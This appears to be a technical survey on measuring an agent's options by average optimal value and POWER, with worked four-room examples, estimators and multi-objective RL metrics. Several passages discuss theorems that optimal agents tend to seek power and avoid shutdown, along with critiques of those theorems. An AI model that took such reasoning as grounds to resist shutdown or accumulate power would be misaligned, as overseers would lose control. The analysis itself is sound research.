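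Another common choice is the simplex, the set of weights that are non-negative and sum to 1. It suits problems where a user wants more of every feature and only has to state how important the features are relative to each other. The usual distributions on the simplex are Dirichlet distributions, which have one positive parameter per weight. If all parameters equal 1, the distribution is uniform. Parameters below 1 favour weightings that put most of the weight on a few features.

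One can also drop the features and give each room its own independent reward, uniform between 0 and 1. Room D then counts as much as the others, and the average optimal value is the expected highest of the four rewards, which is 4/5.

| Distribution | Four-room average | How often C is best | Change if every room's features rise by (1, 1) |
|---|---|---|---|
| Uniform on the circle | 0.543 | 25% | 0 |
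| Standard normal weights | 0.681 | 25% | 0 |
| Each weight uniform on [−1, 1] | 0.417 | 25% | 0 |
| Each weight uniform on [0, 1] | 0.667 | never | +1 |
| Uniform on the simplex | 0.750 | never | +1 |
| Dirichlet, both parameters ½ | 0.818 | never | +1 |
| Independent reward per room, uniform on [0, 1] | 0.800 | 25% | not applicable |

The numbers can be meaningfully compared only between states under the same distribution. The typical size of the rewards differs between rows, so a higher number in one row than in another does not mean that the agent has more options.

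### POWER

Turner and colleagues define POWER for rewards on states, with any distribution of bounded rewards:

POWER(s) = [(1−γ)/γ] · E[V⋆(s) − R(s)].

These two adjustments, already used for the four rooms, remove the starting reward and keep the measure finite as γ approaches 1. The discounts on all later steps sum to γ + γ² + … = γ/(1−γ), so dividing a total by this sum gives a weighted average of reward per step.

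Turner and colleagues work out three cases in which rewards are independent and uniform between 0 and 1. In a dead end, the plain average optimal value is 5 at γ = 0.9 and 50 at γ = 0.99, while POWER is ½ at both. If the agent can either stay where it is or move permanently to one other state, POWER is 2/3, the expected value of the higher of the two rewards. If the agent can visit a neighbouring state but cannot remain there, it can collect the neighbour's reward at most every other step, so POWER is (2/3 + γ/2)/(1+γ), or 0.588 at γ = 0.9.

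POWER never exceeds the expected value of the highest reward in the environment. It reaches this limit if the agent can move with certainty to any state in one step and stay there. If two states can each reach the other in one step with certainty, and rewards lie between 0 and 1, their POWER differs by at most 1−γ. A patient agent, with γ close to 1, therefore loses very little POWER by taking a step it can immediately reverse.

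In the four rooms, the start state has a POWER of 0.8 with independent uniform rewards and 0.543 with linear rewards on the circle. Subtracting the start state's reward makes no difference in the linear case, because that reward already averages 0. The subtraction matters for rewards between 0 and 1, where the average reward in a state is ½.

The paper states that "POWER is sensitive to choice of distribution", and tries to address this by considering many distributions at once. It starts with any distribution of rewards and permutes which states receive which rewards in every possible way. If the occupancies available from one state include a copy of those available from another, obtained by swapping the names of some pairs of states, then at least as many of the permuted distributions give the first state more POWER than the second as give it less.

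This result is of little use for linear rewards. Under the weights (1, 0), room A has a reward of 1 and room C has a reward of 0. Swapping the two would give C a reward of 1, but C's reward is 0 under every weighting. Most permutations therefore produce rewards that are not linear. A few, such as swapping A with B, keep the rewards linear, but the theorem's count includes every permutation.

Turner and colleagues argue that optimal agents tend to avoid shutdown because a shut-down agent is stuck in a single state. In *Instrumental convergence and power-seeking*, Thorstad (2026) raises a different objection by replacing the shutdown state with "Dreamland", a large network of harmless states that an agent can move around but never leave. If Dreamland is big enough, the same theorems imply that most reward functions favour entering it. If we accept this, we can easily remedy the danger by teaching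 agents about Dreamland. We could instead reply that a sophisticated agent would see that the states in Dreamland are much alike and value them similarly, but this gives up the counting argument.

The choice of reward distribution matters a lot in the four-room example. Suppose 97 empty rooms replace room C. If every room has its own independent uniform reward, the average rises from 0.800 to 0.990, and one of the empty rooms is the best choice 97% of the time. If rewards are linear in the two features, all 97 rooms are at (0, 0) and have the same reward, so the average stays at 0.543. Linear rewards treat states with the same features as alike, so someone has to choose the features, and a poor choice would ignore important differences between states.

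Thorstad also objects that permutations reveal little about behaviour, because an agent pursues the rewards it has and not a reshuffled version of them. This is a strong objection to predictions of what an agent will do, but a weaker one to POWER as a description of what an agent could do. POWER does not depend on which goal the agent actually has, although someone must still choose the range of goals used to calculate it.

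### Units, and rewards that do not depend on them

Suppose the environment stays the same, but someone measures the first feature in units half as large, so that room A moves from (1, 0) to (2, 0). The triangle's perimeter becomes 2 + 1 + √5 = 5.236, and the average on the circle rises from 0.543 to 0.833. Room A is now best for 42.6% of directions instead of 37.5%.

The change of units is equivalent to a change in the distribution of weights, because

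w₁·(2φ₁) + w₂·φ₂ = (2w₁)·φ₁ + w₂·φ₂.

Keeping the old features and doubling the first weight would give the same rewards, with the weights on an ellipse instead of a circle. More generally, replacing the features φ with Mφ is equivalent to keeping φ and replacing the weights w with Mᵀw, since w·(Mφ) = (Mᵀw)·φ. A uniform distribution on the sphere is therefore neutral only relative to a given set of units. For the same reason, *Adaptive Smooth Tchebycheff Attention for Multi-Objective Policy Optimization* (2026) warns that differing reward scales can bias an average of this kind.

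One remedy is to standardise the features. In *Does Zero-Shot Reinforcement Learning Exist?*, Touati, Rapin and Ollivier (2022) train features so that each has a mean square of about 1 and is uncorrelated with the others over the states in the agent's data. Without this step, their method could make the features arbitrarily small and compensate elsewhere in the model.

Ollivier (2025), in *Tackling the Zero-Shot RL Loss Directly*, reaches a similar rule by starting from the rewards. Under his "white noise" prior, each state has an independent normal reward with variance 1/ρ(s), where ρ(s) is the share of the data from state s. Each random reward is then approximated by the best-fitting combination of features. Ollivier proves that the resulting weights are normal with mean zero and covariance matrix (E[φφᵀ])⁻¹, where the expectation is over the data. Doubling a feature therefore halves its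 weight and leaves every reward unchanged. If the data covers the four rooms equally, the weights have a variance of 3.69 each and a covariance of −0.31. The average optimal value is then 1.33, whatever the units of the features.

A dependence on the data has replaced the dependence on units. A feature present only in rarely visited states has a small mean square and therefore a large weight. This may be undesirable if the data comes from an agent that happened to avoid part of the world.

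Ollivier also considers priors that do not treat all states as unrelated. A smooth prior makes large differences in reward between successive states unlikely. If the data included many moves between Dreamland's states, this prior would correlate their rewards and so reduce the advantage of Dreamland's size. A goal-reaching prior puts all the reward on one random state. A "scattered" prior uses several goals with random weights. If the weights are standard normal and the total reward is divided by the square root of the number of goals, this prior approaches white noise as that number grows.

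### Expected utility and hypervolume

Researchers in multi-objective reinforcement learning arrived at the same average from another direction. They give the agent several rewards at once, such as ore collected and fuel saved, and want a collection of policies that offers a good trade-off to any user. To compare algorithms, they need to score a whole collection with one number. Felten, Gareev and colleagues (2023), in *Hyperparameter Optimization for Multi-Objective Reinforcement Learning*, write the expected utility of a collection F as

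EU(F) = E[max over v in F of w·v], with w from the simplex,

where v is a policy's vector of expected discounted totals. With objectives in place of features, v is a feature expectation. If the collection includes an optimal policy for every weighting, its expected utility equals the average optimal value over the same weights. Otherwise it is at most that. An algorithm that finds only room A scores 0.5, against the 0.75 that the environment allows. So expected utility measures the quality of a search in a given environment, while average optimal value measures the environment itself.

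Hayes, Rădulescu and colleagues (2021), in *A Practical Guide to Multi-Objective Reinforcement Learning and Planning*, define the metric more broadly, for any distribution over users' utility functions, linear or not. They recommend it over the older, widely used hypervolume, which is the volume of the union of the boxes between a fixed reference point and each policy's totals.

The two metrics give very different results for the four rooms. With the reference point at (0, 0), the boxes for A and B have no area, because each room has none of one feature. The box for D has an area of 0.3 × 0.3 = 0.09, so D accounts for the entire hypervolume, and closing both A and B would leave it unchanged. D adds nothing to expected utility, because no linear user would choose it. Moving the reference point to (−1, −1) raises the hypervolume to 3.09, with D still responsible for 0.09. More generally, Hayes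 and colleagues argue that hypervolume is unsuitable when users' utilities are known to be linear, because it rewards policies in the hollows of the trade-off curve that no linear user wants. D might be the best room for users with nonlinear preferences, in which case hypervolume would correctly count it.

In one example, Hayes and colleagues trained an algorithm to run a dam that had to meet the demand for water without causing floods. During one round of training, the expected utility almost doubled while the hypervolume rose by 30%. They conclude that hypervolume does not reflect what users gain. The example is less persuasive than the general argument, since neither percentage means much by itself. Under simplex weights, adding a constant to every objective adds the same constant to the expected utility, so the percentage change in utility depends on the choice of zero point. The percentage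 change in hypervolume also depends on the choice of reference point.

Both metrics are still regularly used. *On Preference Coverage Collapse from Hindsight Relabeling in Multi-Objective Reinforcement Learning* (Bonin, Strickland and Durand, 2026) uses them as its primary measures. *One Policy, Many Styles* (2026) applies them to humanoid control, with 50 weightings drawn from the same distribution as in training, a Dirichlet with all parameters equal to ½.

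These two papers, however, use the same name for a different formula. Many current algorithms train a single policy that takes the weights as an input, and the two papers average the return that this policy earns for each w, without a maximum over policies. De las Heras Molins, Yalcinkaya and colleagues (2026), in *Controllability in preference-conditioned multi-objective reinforcement learning*, explain that the distinction matters because the version with the maximum assumes that the agent always picks the best policy for the weights it receives. An agent might instead go to B when the weights favour A, and to A when they favour B. Its collection contains both rooms, so the version with the maximum gives 0.75, but users would receive only 0.25 on average. Average optimal value makes the same assumption, so it describes what an ideal agent could do from a state and may overstate what a real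 one would achieve.

Even a correct average can hide large losses for particular users, so Bonin and colleagues also report the share of weightings for which a trained agent earns less than 90% of what a baseline earns. That share was 69% with a common way of reusing past experience and 6% with their modified method.

### Choosing tasks for training

An agent that must handle any w needs weightings to practise on, so researchers again have to pick a distribution. Most zero-shot methods draw these weightings, called task vectors, uniformly from the sphere. Bendib, Perrin-Gilbert and Sigaud (2026) argue in *Improving Zero-Shot Offline RL via Behavioral Task Sampling* that this wastes most of the training. They prove that with d features, the variance of returns across policies, averaged over random tasks, is 1/d times the total variance of the policies' feature expectations. If those feature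 expectations stay within a fixed distance of the origin, the average variance of returns goes to zero as d grows. In the four rooms, for example, the difference in reward between A and C is w₁, whose typical size is 0.71 with two features but 0.1 with a hundred. The agent then has trouble telling good behaviour from bad because of noise in training.

This is the shrinkage that idle features caused above. Part of the problem is scale, since Gaussian weights would remove the factor 1/d, and multiplying all rewards by a constant never changes which policy is best. But rescaling would not make the tasks more relevant, because most random directions would still put nearly all their weight on features that the agent can barely influence.

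Bendib and colleagues instead take stretches of recorded behaviour, add up the discounted features along each one, and scale the total to length 1. Of all weightings of length 1, this one gives the stretch the highest reward, although other behaviour may earn more under the same weights. Across several environments and methods, training on tasks defined by these weightings improved performance on new tasks by 20% on average.

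This is good evidence about training, where the aim is to do well on tasks that people are likely to set, but it would be a poor way to measure an agent's options. If we ignore the start state, recorded visits to rooms A, B and D would give the weights (1, 0), (0, 1) and (0.71, 0.71). None of these makes C the best room, and a visit to C yields no direction at all. The average would also depend on how often the agent had visited each room, so options it had never used would receive little weight.

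*Which Preferences to Train On?* (2026) addresses a different weakness of fixed distributions, which may sample difficult weightings too rarely for the agent to learn them well. Its method adjusts the parameters of a Dirichlet distribution during training to lower the agent's average return, while the agent tries to raise it. Training only on the worst weighting would be simpler, but it would improve only that case and would switch abruptly to a new weighting whenever the worst case changed. For the four rooms, the worst weighting on the simplex is (½, ½), where even an optimal agent earns only 0.5, compared with an average of 0.75.

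Evenly spaced weights also need not produce evenly spaced behaviour. As the weights shift gradually from one objective to the other, the best policy may hardly change for a while and then change rapidly. *SURF* (2026) therefore samples weights more densely where the resulting totals change faster, so that the policies are evenly spaced along the trade-off curve. This is useful for showing a user the full range of compromises. It would be a mistake when computing average optimal value, unless goals were more common where the sampling is denser, because the shape of the achievable set would determine how much each goal counts.

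## Estimating the average from sampled rewards

The average optimal value of the four rooms follows from the perimeter of a triangle. Most achievable sets have too many features for that shortcut and too many corners to list, but we can still estimate the average from a random sample of rewards:

1. Draw N weight vectors from the chosen distribution.
2. For each one, find the best policy for the reward w·φ, exactly or approximately, and record its value from the state of interest.
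3. Average the N values.

The standard error of the estimate, which is its typical distance from the true average, is the standard deviation of the values divided by √N.

In a small, known environment, solving the planning problem for one reward gives the optimal value of every state, so the same N solutions are enough to compare all the states. Storing each policy's feature expectation is also useful for scoring the policy under other weights later.

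### Sampling error

Let R be the radius of the achievable set, meaning the distance from the origin to its furthest point. Suppose the weights change from w to w′. The agent could keep its old policy, whose value would change by (w′ − w)·μ, and this is at most R times the distance between w and w′. The optimal value therefore cannot fall by more than that. The same argument in reverse shows that it cannot rise by more either:

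|h(w) − h(w′)| ≤ R·‖w − w′‖.

With standard normal weights, any function that obeys this inequality has a variance of at most R², by the Gaussian Poincaré inequality. The standard error is therefore at most R/√N. The numbers of features and corners affect this bound only through R. The four rooms have a radius of 1, so the bound for 100 directions is 0.1. The actual standard error is 0.067, and the Gaussian width is 0.681.

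Large errors are also rare. *Representative Action Selection for Large Action Space* (Zhou and Mannor, 2025) uses the Borell–TIS inequality, which limits how far the maximum of jointly normal, mean-zero variables is likely to be from its mean. The chance that the maximum is at least u away from its mean is at most 2·exp(−u²/2σ²), where σ is the largest standard deviation among the variables. For a single draw of the weights, the variables are the values w·μ, and σ = R. An average over N draws is also a maximum of this kind, because the agent picks a policy separately for each draw, and its σ is at most R/√N. If R = 1, 738 draws are enough to bring the error below 0.1 with 95% probability, however many features there are.

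The radius R depends on the position of the origin, although the average under these weights does not. For the dead end with features (1, 1), whose average is 0, an estimate from 100 normal weightings has a standard error of 0.141. All of this error comes from a reward that the agent cannot affect. Averaging h(w) − w·c instead of h(w), where c is a fixed point near the middle of the set, removes this noise. The extra term has a mean of zero, and R becomes the distance from c to the furthest point of the set. For the dead end, setting c = (1, 1) eliminates the error.

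Another method pairs each w with −w. The term w·c cancels within each pair, so we don't need to choose a centre. With 100 independent directions on the circle, the standard error for the four rooms is 0.040. Using 50 directions and their opposites also requires solving 100 planning problems, but reduces the standard error to 0.015. Centring at (0.375, 0.375), the average position of the best room, gives a similar standard error of 0.014.

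### Comparing two states with the same directions

Suppose that a second state leads only to rooms A and B. Its achievable set is the slanted side of the triangle, and its average optimal value on the circle is 0.450, compared with 0.543 for the original state. The loss of room C therefore costs 0.093. (This assumes that D is closed too. If D stayed open, it would become a corner of the smaller set, and the drop would be 0.076.)

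If we draw a separate set of 100 directions for each state, the estimated difference has a standard error of 0.068, nearly as large as the difference itself. The estimates would put the two states in the wrong order about 8% of the time.

Using the same 100 directions for both states reduces the standard error to 0.019. When A or B is the best room, the two optimal values are identical, so those directions add no noise to the comparison. The values differ only when both weights are negative. The estimated difference also cannot have the wrong sign, because one achievable set contains the other, so its optimal value is at least as high in every direction. Matching this precision with separate samples would take about 1,240 directions per state.

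The benefit depends on how strongly the two optimal values are correlated. If one set is a copy of the other shifted by c, their optimal values in direction w differ by w·c, which can be large even though the averages are equal. Including −w along with each sampled w cancels this difference.

### Bias from imperfect policies

Every policy that a learning algorithm finds has a feature expectation in the achievable set, so its value is at most h(w) and often less. The policies therefore give an inner approximation of the set, and the estimated average is too low. Drawing more directions does not correct this error, because it comes from the policies.

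Underestimates can change the ranking of states if they are not all too low by the same percentage. The percentage can vary because learning is harder from some states, often those with more options to explore. In the four rooms, suppose that training always succeeds from the state with only A and B. From the state with A, B and C, suppose it fails for 20% of directions, and the agent then picks a room at random, which earns 0 on average. The estimate for the better state falls to 0.8 × 0.543 = 0.435, below the 0.450 for the worse one. Any failure rate above 17% reverses the order. The SafeLife experiments relied on learned value networks, so they could have had the same kind of error.

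One remedy is to score every stored policy under every sampled weighting and use the best score for each weighting, which takes only dot products. With 100 weightings and a 20% failure rate, the stored policies would almost certainly include one for each of A, B and C, and the bias would disappear. This works less well if training fails in the same way every time, for instance because the agent never discovers a room.

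The bias is reliably downward only if the values come from what the policies achieve. A learner's prediction of its policy's value can be too high. The best of several noisy test results can also be too high, because it is partly due to luck. Choosing the policy first and then measuring its value in new trials avoids this.

Exact solutions for some directions also bound the optimal value in others. The best stored policy gives a lower bound, and sublinearity gives an upper bound. In the four rooms, the optimal value is 1 for both (1, 0) and (0, 1), so for (0.6, 0.8) it must lie between 0.8, the value of room B, and 0.6 × 1 + 0.8 × 1 = 1.4.

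### Testing on fresh directions

Policies that do well on the directions used to find them may do worse on others. Brantley and colleagues tested this in 2021 with their approximate version of the set-valued backup, which keeps only the furthest point in each of 50, 100 or 175 random directions. They used three small environments with γ = 0.9:

- mountain car, where the agent accelerates a car left or right, with nine features;
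- an 18×18 grid, with the two coordinates as features;
- a similar grid in which the agent has only a noisy indication of its position.

The error after each pass was the difference between how far the current set and its backup extended in a given direction. It would be zero for the exact achievable set. In new random directions, the error levelled off above zero as the passes continued, but keeping more points reduced it. The error was larger in mountain car and in the noisy grid, where the sets have more dimensions and need more points to describe their boundaries.

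The error in this test is the difference between a set and its own backup, which can be much smaller than the set's distance from the true set. If the difference is ε, the distance can be as large as ε/(1−γ), or 10ε at γ = 0.9. Brantley and colleagues derive this limit for a cautious variant of their method, which starts from a policy the agent can always follow, such as stopping, and replaces a stored point only with a better one. The variant always stays inside the true set, so it can only underestimate optimal values. The basic version converged quickly in practice but has no such guarantee, because a tiny change in a set can greatly change which points the method keeps.

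These experiments required an exact model of a small world. Later zero-shot methods can learn from recorded data instead. With many of these methods, sampling thousands of directions takes little compute, but the policies may still be poor in some of those directions.

Di Ventura and colleagues analyse methods that store a list of policies and, at each step, take the action that looks best according to any of them. Their bound on the loss has three terms. One covers rewards that are not linear in the features, and another covers errors in the learned feature expectations. The remaining term is

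[2/(1−γ)] × (largest length of a feature vector) × (distance from w to the nearest training weights).

We get the last term by applying the inequality for h twice, once to the optimal value and once to the stored policy. It can be loose. With γ = 0.95, feature vectors of length at most 1 and a distance of 0.1, it allows a loss of 4, while no policy can earn more than 20 under weights of length 1.

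Di Ventura and colleagues also measured these errors in Four Rooms, a standard test grid (unrelated to rooms A to D) whose 104 cells are few enough to compute each one exactly. With a fixed number of stored policies, the loss from missing policies grew as they added features. A single model that takes the weights as input avoided this loss, but its feature expectations were much less accurate, and they also got worse with more features. Such a model fits poorly on rewards far from those in training. The methods had similar total errors.

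One can estimate the average by combining a fast model with a small number of exact solutions. The model estimates the values for thousands of directions. One then solves a few dozen new directions exactly, subtracts the model's values from the exact values for those directions, and adds the average difference to the model's average. The result is unbiased if the exact solutions are optimal. When comparing states, one should measure this difference separately for each state.

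### Convenient test weights can miss a loss

The fresh directions should also be varied. The scores in Yang's example of convenient weights show how a test at the four corners of a box of weights misses the loss of the total (1, 2):

| Weights | Score of (0, 0) | Score of (0, 4) | Score of (1, 2), given up |
|---|---|---|---|
| (1, 1) | 0 | 4 | 3 |
| (1, −1) | 0 | −4 | −1 |
| (−1, 1) | 0 | 4 | 1 |
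| (−1, −1) | 0 | −4 | −3 |
| (1, 0) | 0 | 0 | 1 |

Testing only the corners of the box can miss the largest loss, as it would in this case. Optimal value is convex in the weights, so it is largest at a corner, but the loss is the difference between two convex functions and can be largest elsewhere.

On the circle, (1, 2) is the best total for 14.8% of directions. Twenty random directions would all miss this range only 4% of the time. The average optimal value falls by 0.075, from 1.348 to 1.273.

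Yang proves that for every v ≥ 2, there are environments where the set of achievable feature totals has v corners and detecting every possible loss takes at least v different weightings. A random sample that misses a very narrow cone of weightings will usually still give a good estimate of the average, since the cone contributes little to it. But the loss could be serious for someone whose goal lies in that cone.

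### Small representative sets of actions

Zhou and colleagues study how many sampled rewards it takes to find a good collection of single actions, a question that also arises for policies. In their setting, someone wants to keep a few actions out of a very large number. For example, a pharmacy might be able to stock only some of the available drugs, without knowing in advance which patients will come. The paper's algorithm draws a random reward, keeps the best action for it, and repeats this K times.

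If we treat each deterministic policy as a single action, with its feature expectation as the features, the algorithm produces a collection of stored policies like those described above. With standard normal weights, the expected loss from using only this collection is the amount by which the collection underestimates the Gaussian width. In the four rooms, ten draws have a 5.6% chance of missing room C, a 0.9% chance of missing A, and the same chance of missing B. The expected loss is about 0.012, compared with a Gaussian width of 0.681.

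For larger problems, Zhou and colleagues bound the expected loss by dividing the actions into m clusters of similar actions. The bound adds up three terms:

- the largest Gaussian width of any one cluster, which limits the loss from keeping a different action in the right cluster;
- a constant times ε√(log m), where ε is the largest distance between two actions in the same cluster;
- a term for clusters that the algorithm never samples, which shrinks as K grows.

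The full set of actions can therefore be very wide, as long as it consists of a moderate number of tight clusters. The algorithm does not need the clusters as input. It tends to miss clusters that rarely contain the best action, but missing them has little effect on average.

In Zhou and Mannor's version, the last term is

√(Σ p(1−p)²ᴷ × E[width²]),

where p is the probability that the best action lies in a given cluster, and the width is the gap between the highest and lowest values under the sampled weights. If each of the four rooms is its own cluster, the other two terms are zero. With K = 10, the bound is 0.046, about four times the actual loss.

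An unreliable solver slows the search, but extra draws can make up for this. If the solver finds the best action with probability at least 1−δ, each draw samples a cluster with probability at least (1−δ)p instead of p. In one experiment, Zhou and colleagues chose 10 actions out of 500 and replaced the exact solver with 300 rounds of trial and error per reward. Their method used 3,000 trials in total and lost less than two standard algorithms for choosing combinations of actions, which each used at least 30,000 trials. The rewards were synthetic and similar for neighbouring actions, which suits the method well.

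It can take far more samples to find a good collection of policies than to estimate the average. For example, if an agent makes 20 yes-or-no choices, each recorded as 0 or 1 by its own feature, the achievable set has about a million corners and a Gaussian width of 7.98. If we centre the set and compute the exact optimal value in 100 random directions, the standard error of the estimate is 0.13. But if we store those 100 policies and use the best of them for each new weighting, they earn only about two-thirds of the true average. The collection needs more samples because it must contain good policies for unsampled directions too, while the estimate needs only the optimal values in the sampled ones.

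Zhou and Mannor extend the algorithm to problems with many states. For each state, they keep the best action from each of K sampled environments. Their bound on the expected loss in the worst state grows only with the square root of the logarithm of the number of states. When the agent is restricted to the kept actions in every state, its total loss can be up to 1/(1−γ) times that loss, or 100 times at γ = 0.99.

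The paper's simplest theorem assumes that the optimal value after each action is linear in normally distributed parameters. When only the reward weights vary and the agent has further choices to make, this value is usually piecewise linear instead, so the theorem does not apply. A broader theorem allows nonlinear values but requires that actions with similar features rarely differ greatly in value. One would have to check this condition for the specific environment.

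## Judging what raises the average and what leaves it unchanged

To see which changes to an agent's options affect the average, we start with the four rooms, because we can open and close them one at a time. The weights here come from the circle, and E is a new room with features (10, 0).

### Opening and closing single rooms

| Change | Average if D is open | Average if D is closed |
|---|---|---|
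| None | 0.543 | 0.543 |
| Close C | 0.467 | 0.450 |
| Close A (or B) | 0.348 | 0.318 |
| Close A and C | 0.242 | 0 |
| Add E | 3.350 | 3.350 |
| Add E, then close A | 3.350 | 3.350 |
| Add E, then close B | 3.204 | 3.183 |

Closing a room lowers the average only through the directions where that room was the best. The drop equals the share of those directions multiplied by the room's average lead over the next best room. With D open, A is best in 37.5% of directions, with an average lead of 0.521, so closing it lowers the average by 0.196. C is best in 25% of directions, with an average lead of only 0.304, so closing it gives the drop of 0.076 reported earlier. D is never the best room, so closing it leaves the average unchanged.

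This makes a room's contribution depend on which other rooms are open. Room A is worth 0.196 at first but nothing once E is open, because E beats A whenever the first weight is positive and C beats A whenever it is negative. D becomes useful when other rooms close. It is worth 0.030 if A closes. If C closes too, D is worth 0.242, because the agent would otherwise have only B. Such a backup doesn't raise the average unless the transition function already includes the chance that a room will close. An exact copy of room A wouldn't raise it either, although a cautious planner might want one.

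Opening E raises the average from 0.543 to 3.350 because E is far away, not because it adds variety. The achievable set is a triangle both before and after. E is the best room in 48.4% of directions, not much more than A's original 37.5%, but its average lead is 5.80. A room can't be best in much more than half of all directions, however far away it is, because it does badly in the opposite ones. But its lead grows in proportion to its distance. An agent with access to one extreme outcome can therefore have a much higher average than an agent with many moderate ones. Whether that is reasonable depends on whether ten units of the first feature matter ten times as much as one.

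The loss for some goals can also be large when the average loss is small. Closing B lowers the average by 36% in the original four rooms, but by only 4% when E is open. The worst loss for any weights of length 1 is 0.762 in both cases, which is the distance from B to D, the nearest point the agent can still achieve. This loss occurs at weights of about (−0.39, 0.92), for which E is a poor substitute for B. The worst-case loss is the better guide if the agent will serve one unknown user and nobody else's gains can compensate that user. But it ignores how many goals are affected, so a loss in one narrow cone of directions can count as much as a loss in half of all directions.

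### Growth with the number of options

Now suppose that each room has its own one-hot feature and an independent reward. The average is the expected highest reward among the rooms. It rises with every new room, but by less each time.

| Rooms | Standard normal rewards | Uniform rewards on [0, 1] |
|---|---|---|
| 2 | 0.564 | 0.667 |
| 3 | 0.846 | 0.750 |
| 4 | 1.029 | 0.800 |
| 10 | 1.539 | 0.909 |
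| 50 | 2.249 | 0.980 |
| 100 | 2.508 | 0.990 |

With uniform rewards, the average optimal value for n rooms is n/(n+1). With normal rewards, going from 50 rooms to 100 adds 0.259, less than the third room alone adds. *Accurate approximation of the expected value, standard deviation, and probability density function* (Balakrishnan, Rychtář and colleagues, 2024) gives a simple formula for the normal case, (0.2069 ln ln n + 0.942)⁴, which is accurate for up to 100 million draws. For a million rooms, it gives about 4.87.

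The same numbers have a geometric meaning. One-hot rooms are all equally far apart, so they are the corners of a regular simplex, the generalisation of an equilateral triangle to more dimensions. *Mean Width of a Regular Simplex* (Finch, 2011) relates the mean width of this shape to the expected gap between the largest and smallest of n normal draws. By symmetry, the expected largest draw is half that gap, and it grows like √(2 ln n) for large n.

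These figures use normally distributed weights. If the weights came from the sphere instead, each room's weight would shrink as rooms were added, as with idle features. The average would therefore peak at 0.548 with four rooms and fall to 0.251 with 100, making an agent with more rooms look less capable.

How quickly the average levels off depends on how often very high rewards occur. Measured in standard deviations of a single reward, the best of 100 rooms is on average 1.70 above the mean for uniform rewards, 2.51 for normal rewards, and 4.19 for exponential rewards, which are occasionally very high. So the claim that extra options soon stop mattering depends partly on what goals are assumed.

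With two rooms, correlated rewards can give a higher average than independent ones. If one room's reward is always the negative of the other's, the average is 0.798 instead of 0.564, a factor of √2 higher. Kabluchko, Litvak and Zaporozhets (2015), in *Mean width of regular polytopes and expected maxima of correlated Gaussian variables*, discuss an old conjecture that this factor cannot exceed √(n/(n−1)) for n normal rewards with mean 0 and variance 1. For 100 rooms, that would limit the improvement to 0.5%. They prove a version of the conjecture for large n.

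Suppose there are 50 features, and for each one the agent can choose a room with +1 of it or a room with −1 of it. Kabluchko and colleagues also prove that the average for these 100 rooms is at least as high as for 100 independent rooms, and at most 0.5% higher. Having half as many weights therefore doesn't lower the average, as long as the agent can push each feature both up and down.

All these rooms have rewards of the same typical size. Distance raises the average much faster than adding more rooms like these. In the original example, adding room E raises the average under normal weights from 0.681 to 4.20, while reaching 4.20 with independent standard normal rooms would take about 40,000 of them.

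Doubling the number of separate choices that the agent can combine doubles the average, whereas doubling the number of rooms that exclude each other adds a little to it. In the earlier example of yes-or-no choices, each recorded by its own feature, every choice adds 0.399 to the average under normal weights, so twenty choices give 7.98 and forty give 15.96.

### Delay and difficulty

Suppose an agent reaches a room after ten steps instead of one, and every state on the way has features of zero. Its discounted total from the room is γ¹⁰/(1−γ) times the room's features, which becomes γ⁹ times the features after the usual rescaling by (1−γ)/γ. The room therefore counts 0.387 as much as it would one step away at γ = 0.9, and 0.914 as much at γ = 0.99.

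Delay therefore pulls a room's point towards the origin. If A alone is ten steps away, its point moves from (1, 0) to (0.387, 0) at γ = 0.9. The average falls from 0.543 to 0.392, most of the way to the 0.348 it would be without A. D also becomes a corner of the set and is the best room in about 2% of directions. At γ = 0.99, the average falls only to 0.520, and D stays inside the triangle.

Moving C ten steps away would not change the average, since the agent collects zero on the way and zero when it arrives. If the states on the way had features, the room's point would move towards their discounted average instead of towards the origin. A long route through states with rewarded features can therefore be worth more than a short route through states with no features.

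The discount rate determines how much distant options matter. At γ = 0.9, reaching a room about seven steps later halves its contribution, while at γ = 0.99 it takes a delay of about 69 steps. Two people who agree on the environment, the features and the weights can therefore still rank states differently if they assume different discount rates.

Delay lowers the average, but the difficulty of finding an option does not. Turner and colleagues illustrate this with two states. In the first, half of the actions lead to one final state and half to another. The second offers three final states, but two of them can each be reached by only one of 10^(10^10) actions. If rewards are independent and uniform, an optimal agent averages 2/3 from the first state and 3/4 from the second. An agent that learns by trial and error will almost certainly never find the two hidden actions, so from the second state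 it reaches only the easy final state and averages ½.

To fix this, they replace the optimal policy in the definition with the best policy the agent knows for each reward. In the example, an agent that starts before these two states and acts at random averages 1/2. Once it has found the three easy final states, it averages 3/4, and once it knows all five, it averages 5/6. This version is closer to what people usually mean by power, since nobody has the power to win the lottery just because some ticket will win. However, this version requires a model of what the agent knows, which the ordinary average doesn't need.

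### Larger sets and larger averages

If one achievable set contains another, its average optimal value is at least as high. It is strictly higher if the two sets differ and every range of directions has positive probability.

The converse is false. Suppose one state leads to A, B and C, and another leads only to C and E. Their averages are 0.543 and 3.183. The first state is still better for 26.6% of directions, those where B is the best room available from either state. The second is better for 48.4%, and the two tie for the rest. A higher average means that the gains outweigh the losses across the chosen distribution, but the agent may no longer be able to do everything it could do before.

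Agents may usually pass over a state with a higher average, because the average depends on how much reward they can get, while how often they choose a state depends only on whether it is the better option. Turner and colleagues give an example in which an agent can go to one of two states, again with independent uniform rewards. The first state offers three final states and has a POWER of 3/4 for a perfectly patient agent. The second offers only two of those three and has a POWER of 2/3, but it is the more direct route to them. Going to the first state is optimal only if the third final state has the highest reward, which happens 1/3 of the time. In the other 2/3 of cases, the agent goes to the second state, even though it has less POWER.

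### Power as a range of lotteries

*Will artificial agents pursue power by default?* (Tarsney, 2025) also starts from containment. It models an agent's situation as a finite tree of choices and chance events, ending in one of at least three outcomes. Each strategy produces a lottery, which assigns a probability to each outcome, and a situation is more powerful if it makes a wider range of lotteries available.

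The geometry is the same as for the achievable set. A lottery is a vector with one entry per outcome, the agent's utilities are the weights, and the available lotteries form a convex set because the agent can randomize. The highest expected utility is the support function of that set.

Tarsney then asks what an agent with unknown goals would choose. A "random agent" maximizes expected utility and breaks ties at random. Its utilities are drawn from a distribution that treats all outcomes alike, rules out no range of utility functions in advance, and gives zero probability to complete indifference. The results below hold for every such distribution.

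| The first situation has more power than the second if its lotteries | How often a random agent chooses the first |
|---|---|
| include all of the second's, and more | more than half the time |
| contain all of the second's strictly inside them | always (with probability 1) |
| include all of the second's after relabelling the outcomes, and more | at least half the time |
| contain all of the second's strictly inside them after relabelling | more than half the time |

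If we treat feature totals like lotteries, the four rooms show the difference between the first two definitions. A state that leads only to D corresponds to a point strictly inside the triangle, so the start state is better for every weighting except (0, 0). A state that leads only to A and B corresponds to one side of the triangle, so the start state is better only when C is the best room, which is true in 25% of directions.

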